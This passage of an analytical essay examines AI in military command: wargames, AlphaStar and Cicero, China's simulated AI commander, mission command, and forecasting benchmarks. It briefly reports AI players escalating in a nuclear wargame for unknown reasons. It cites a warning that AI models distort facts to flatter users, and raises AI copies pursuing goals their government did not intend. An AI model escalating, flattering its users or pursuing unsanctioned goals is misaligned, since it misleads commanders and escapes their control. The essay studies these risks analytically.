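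The exercise does not support such a broad conclusion. The students missed Taiwan too, and nobody seems to have asked the machine what they had left out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Machines have also gone beyond human precedent before. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and found ways of playing that surprised grandmasters. Wilcox and Metcalf reply to such examples that self-play is only as good as the simulation. This is a fair point about war, because nobody can write down its rules completely.

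Their evidence about the staff is more persuasive, although they call it anecdotal. A better model would make fewer mistakes like those that misled the Pacific team, but officers who had seen it succeed for months would have even less reason to check its next plan. The machine did not command anything in either exercise, so neither exercise tests how well it could.

### Tests against an enemy who can respond

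A test of AI, like the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002, reveals more when the enemy is free to respond.

The Air Force wants to use AI to play the enemy as well as advise its own side. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent every entity in a wargame and play against people or each other, but a year later this was still a plan. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's analysis office, said it did not really know how to include the fog of war, even for its own side, and hoped that AI models of individual commanders might help.

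Some people have already run games of this kind. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a Marine Corps tournament that set people against AI. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. As the title suggests, League and Dawson think nobody yet knows why AI players escalate in such games. A government would need to know that before letting an AI manage a crisis.

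Commercial games provide better evidence that machines can handle an opponent who is free to respond. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. A single program directed every soldier and worker on its side and could see only the ground near its own units. It played against people who could try anything the game allowed. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league for Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. To do well, Cicero had to predict what particular people would do and persuade them to cooperate.

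AlphaStar is probably the clearest example of a single controller successfully directing every action of a whole force. But its units obeyed at once, never got tired and never hid the loss of a position. The rules stayed the same between matches, and the program had played far more of them than any person could in a lifetime. Its results count against the idea that a thinking enemy always defeats a central planner, but they don't show how a machine would perform when its reports are false and it has only one chance.

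### China's simulated commander

Chinese researchers have gone further than the Americans in giving a machine formal command, though only in simulations. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a project at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, made public in 2024 by a team under the engineer Jia Chenxing. The AI commander has supreme authority over all branches of the armed forces in large simulated wars. The team modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and weaknesses.

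The Communist Party does not allow AI to lead the armed forces outside the laboratory, so the simulated commander never has to deal with real reports, tired soldiers or an enemy its designers did not program. Copying a human commander's flaws may make it a useful training opponent, but it also means the project does not really test how well a machine could command without imitating people.

A second Chinese system advises human commanders. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that in simulated amphibious landings the system made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced officers and identified relevant information with over 90 percent accuracy. Neither figure measures the outcome of the landings. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the army has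 deployed what appears to be the same system with battalions, while The Defense Post describes only tests.

The Chinese military insists publicly that people will keep the final decision. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that the army's official newspaper ran 45 articles making this point in 2018 and 153 in 2025. That is a 3.4-fold increase, while the newspaper's coverage of AI grew 2.6-fold. Lim acknowledges that the counts measure what the institution is willing to print, not what its officers believe.

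Lim thinks China's leader, Xi Jinping, may nevertheless hope that AI can make up for commanders he has removed. By January 2026, five of the six men he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. But officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that their units are ready even when they are not. An AI system that relies on readiness reports, supply figures or exercise results would learn from false data and overstate the certainty of its conclusions. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, would be affected much less.

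The newspaper discusses both false reporting and bad training data, but Lim found no article that connected fear of the purges with the quality of the data that military AI needs. According to Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the newspaper did warn in June 2026 of a related danger, that AI models may distort facts to suit what their users already believe. A commander could then be falsely reassured by both frightened officers and the software that summarizes their reports.

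### Whether AI will centralize command

Wilcox and Metcalf think careless use of AI threatens mission command. They argue that it depends on trust, shared understanding and a commander's feel for the condition of particular units, which an automated staff cannot supply. They also fear that officers who leave their thinking to a machine will lose the judgment that makes delegation safe. A captain who has always taken the software's first suggestion might not know what to do when the link fails at Mill Bridge.

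In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at Marine Corps University, and Jake Kwon, an Army general, expect AI to strengthen mission command. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander picks key terrain using software that analyzes drone and satellite data. Algorithms then suggest where to set ambushes, and the platoon leaders adjust the suggestions and give their own orders. They write that this approach, taken to its conclusion, could let a soldier state the commander's intent to a swarm of robots and leave the method to them.

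Suppose the captain at Mill Bridge has four armed robots instead of a platoon. She tells them to stop enemy vehicles from reaching Halden and to stay south of the canal. If the bridge is down and jamming cuts the link, the robots could work out that the farm bridge is the next crossing. But a column of cars carrying families out of the northern woods might arrive there first. A human lieutenant would know without being told that the captain's order did not apply to them. The robots would need either an explicit limit or enough shared background to reach the same conclusion.

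Jensen and Kwon recognize this problem. They make delegation to a machine conditional on a common set of reference points, and want the Army to collect examples from exercises and past decisions. They also suggest that the machine report how likely it is to succeed with the means it has. This would partly serve the same purpose as the captain's 22:00 meeting with her battalion commander, because it would let the superior discover a misunderstanding before the operation began.

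The two sides are partly discussing different uses of AI. Wilcox and Metcalf studied senior planners who asked AI for a whole plan, whereas Jensen and Kwon describe small units that use it to carry out a commander's intent. A company commander has far fewer people to interpret the map than a brigade does. Software that did a staff's work on her tablet would narrow that gap and let her make more decisions herself. At brigade headquarters, the same software could track every platoon and write orders for all of them. Matei and Reed favour AI in command but worry about this second possibility.

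The United States' use of Maven fits the more centralized possibility, since software at headquarters proposed which unit should strike, from which direction and with what weapon. But air forces planned strikes centrally long before AI, so the Iran case does not show that AI caused the centralization. The German army may be a more relevant example, because it supervised junior officers more closely once it had good radios. Armies that want AI to strengthen mission command will probably have to decide in advance what headquarters may not order, because centralized control is more convenient.

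### Whether intelligence wins long contests

All of these systems assist human commanders. A single machine strategist would go further, choosing the aims of campaigns and directing them for months or years. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student there, argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that superior intelligence would bring less advantage in such work than people expect.

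Barak and Edelman argue that more computing power and data can produce enormous advantages in short tasks with clear results, but that extra analysis brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy because the world is so unpredictable over long periods. They point out that the leaders of countries and large companies are not usually the people with the greatest measured intelligence. They also expect human leaders to have AI tools for the short tasks, which would remove much of the advantage a machine strategist might otherwise have.

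The first argument is partly right, because errors accumulate over a long plan. A machine that predicts each stage of a war correctly 80 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of predicting twenty stages in a row, compared with about 0.1 percent for a human strategist who is right 70 percent of the time. The machine is more accurate, but neither is reliable enough to justify basing a war on its long plan.

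However, a strategist can make decisions as the war unfolds rather than settle twenty stages in advance. Suppose two sides fight 25 engagements of equal importance, and the machine's better decisions give its side a 55 percent chance of winning each one. That side then has about a 69 percent chance of winning most of them. Over 101 engagements, the chance rises to about 84 percent. A small advantage is more valuable in a long contest because luck tends to even out. This would not hold if the first engagement decided the war, or if the enemy learned how the machine made its choices.

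Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger against a machine that relies on one long plan than against one that keeps revising its plan. Their point about human leaders with tools is harder to judge. In the years after 2000, chess players who used computers could still beat computers playing alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less and less to add. The thousands of plans in DASH 2 suggest how this could happen in a headquarters. A leader who can check only a few of the machine's plans must either slow it down or accept most of what it proposes.

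### Copies of one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a case for central direction that does not depend on great intelligence. He argues that the main advantage of digital minds will be that people can copy them. A chief executive today has little time for any one part of the company and must trust managers who have aims of their own. If a company could run thousands of copies of its chief executive, each could look closely at one product or team and share what it learned with the others.

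Patel was writing about companies, but armies have the same difficulties with attention and trust. A copy with each platoon could send its full reasoning, including guesses like the lieutenant's about the six enemy vehicles, and a copy at brigade could read all of it. Copies would also have no careers to protect, so they would have no reason to hide a lost position, as some Ukrainian officers did, or to exaggerate the importance of their own sector, as German armoured commanders did. This would weaken two of the sceptic's best arguments, because somebody in the force already knows much of what headquarters fails to learn.

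The copies still could not report vehicles that none of their sensors can detect, and jamming could still cut the link between them. Each copy would then have to decide using only what it knows, so decision-making would be decentralized even though the same mind was making every decision. An army of copies might practise mission command unusually well, since each copy could guess what the others would do without asking.

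Copies would also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten human commanders each have a 10 percent chance of misreading an enemy's move, independently of one another. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 65 percent, but the chance that six or more do is only about one in 7,000. If ten copies reason alike from the same information, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10 percent. The army of copies would suffer fewer small failures but many more total ones. Human commanders are not independent either, since they attend the same schools. An army could reduce the danger by using several different models or by telling some copies to argue against the rest.

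An enemy who found such a shared weakness could exploit it everywhere, as British codebreakers did with the U-boats' radio orders. The outdated database record in the Minab case is a milder example, because every program and officer relying on that database would have seen a naval base.

Patel's argument about trust also depends on the people in charge being able to trust the original AI. Even if its copies do not compete with one another, they may all pursue a goal their government did not intend. China keeps its AI commander inside a simulation because it reserves command for the Party. The unexplained escalation in League and Dawson's game gives other governments a reason to be careful too.

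### How well machines predict people

Both positions depend on how well a machine can predict what people will do. General Mattis thought that no technology would make such predictions accurate, but in 2008 nobody had measured how accurate a machine's predictions could be. Researchers now measure this accuracy by asking AI models and skilled people the same questions about future events, then comparing their answers with what happens.

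The best-known comparison of human and AI forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group. It uses the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance to something that then happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its trend line suggested that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since the October results, so the best of them may now forecast as well as the best people.

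That would be a remarkable achievement, but it would not give a machine strategist a decisive advantage in foresight. An opponent could hire superforecasters or use a similar model. Forecasters can also improve only so much. Suppose Red's leader has a 70 percent chance of giving in to a blockade. Over many such cases, a perfect forecaster, who always says 70 percent, will score 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60 percent will score 0.22, and one who says 50 percent will score 0.25. The perfect forecaster does only slightly better than a good one, as Barak and Edelman would expect, because most of the remaining error is chance.

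Forecasts that are quick and easy to produce help Patel's argument more than perfect ones do. A planner predicting how an action will spread through a society may need hundreds of separate judgments. Experts supplied them for the model of roadside bombs in Iraq, which had 155 links, but few headquarters could ask them to repeat the work every morning. A machine that forecasts as well as an expert could revise every link whenever a report arrived. The revised model would still be unreliable, though, if most of the judgments were only slightly better than guesses.

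ForecastBench mostly tests predictions of whether something will happen, but commanders also need to predict what difference an action would make. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested something closer to this in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). They asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, in which researchers showed people different messages and measured how their answers changed. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is evidence against any claim that human responses are wholly unpredictable.

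In those experiments, researchers averaged the answers of large groups of ordinary Americans, who had no reason to mislead anyone. An enemy leader is one person, with advisers, secrets and a strong interest in doing what the other side does not expect. A machine might therefore predict fairly well how a city's residents will react to a power cut, but be much worse at predicting whether their president will then negotiate.

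Armies could test a machine's forecasts by having it record, before each operation, the probability of each of several enemy responses. After a few hundred forecasts, they could compare its accuracy with that of their own intelligence officers. They would also have to examine the results honestly, which they often fail to do. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.
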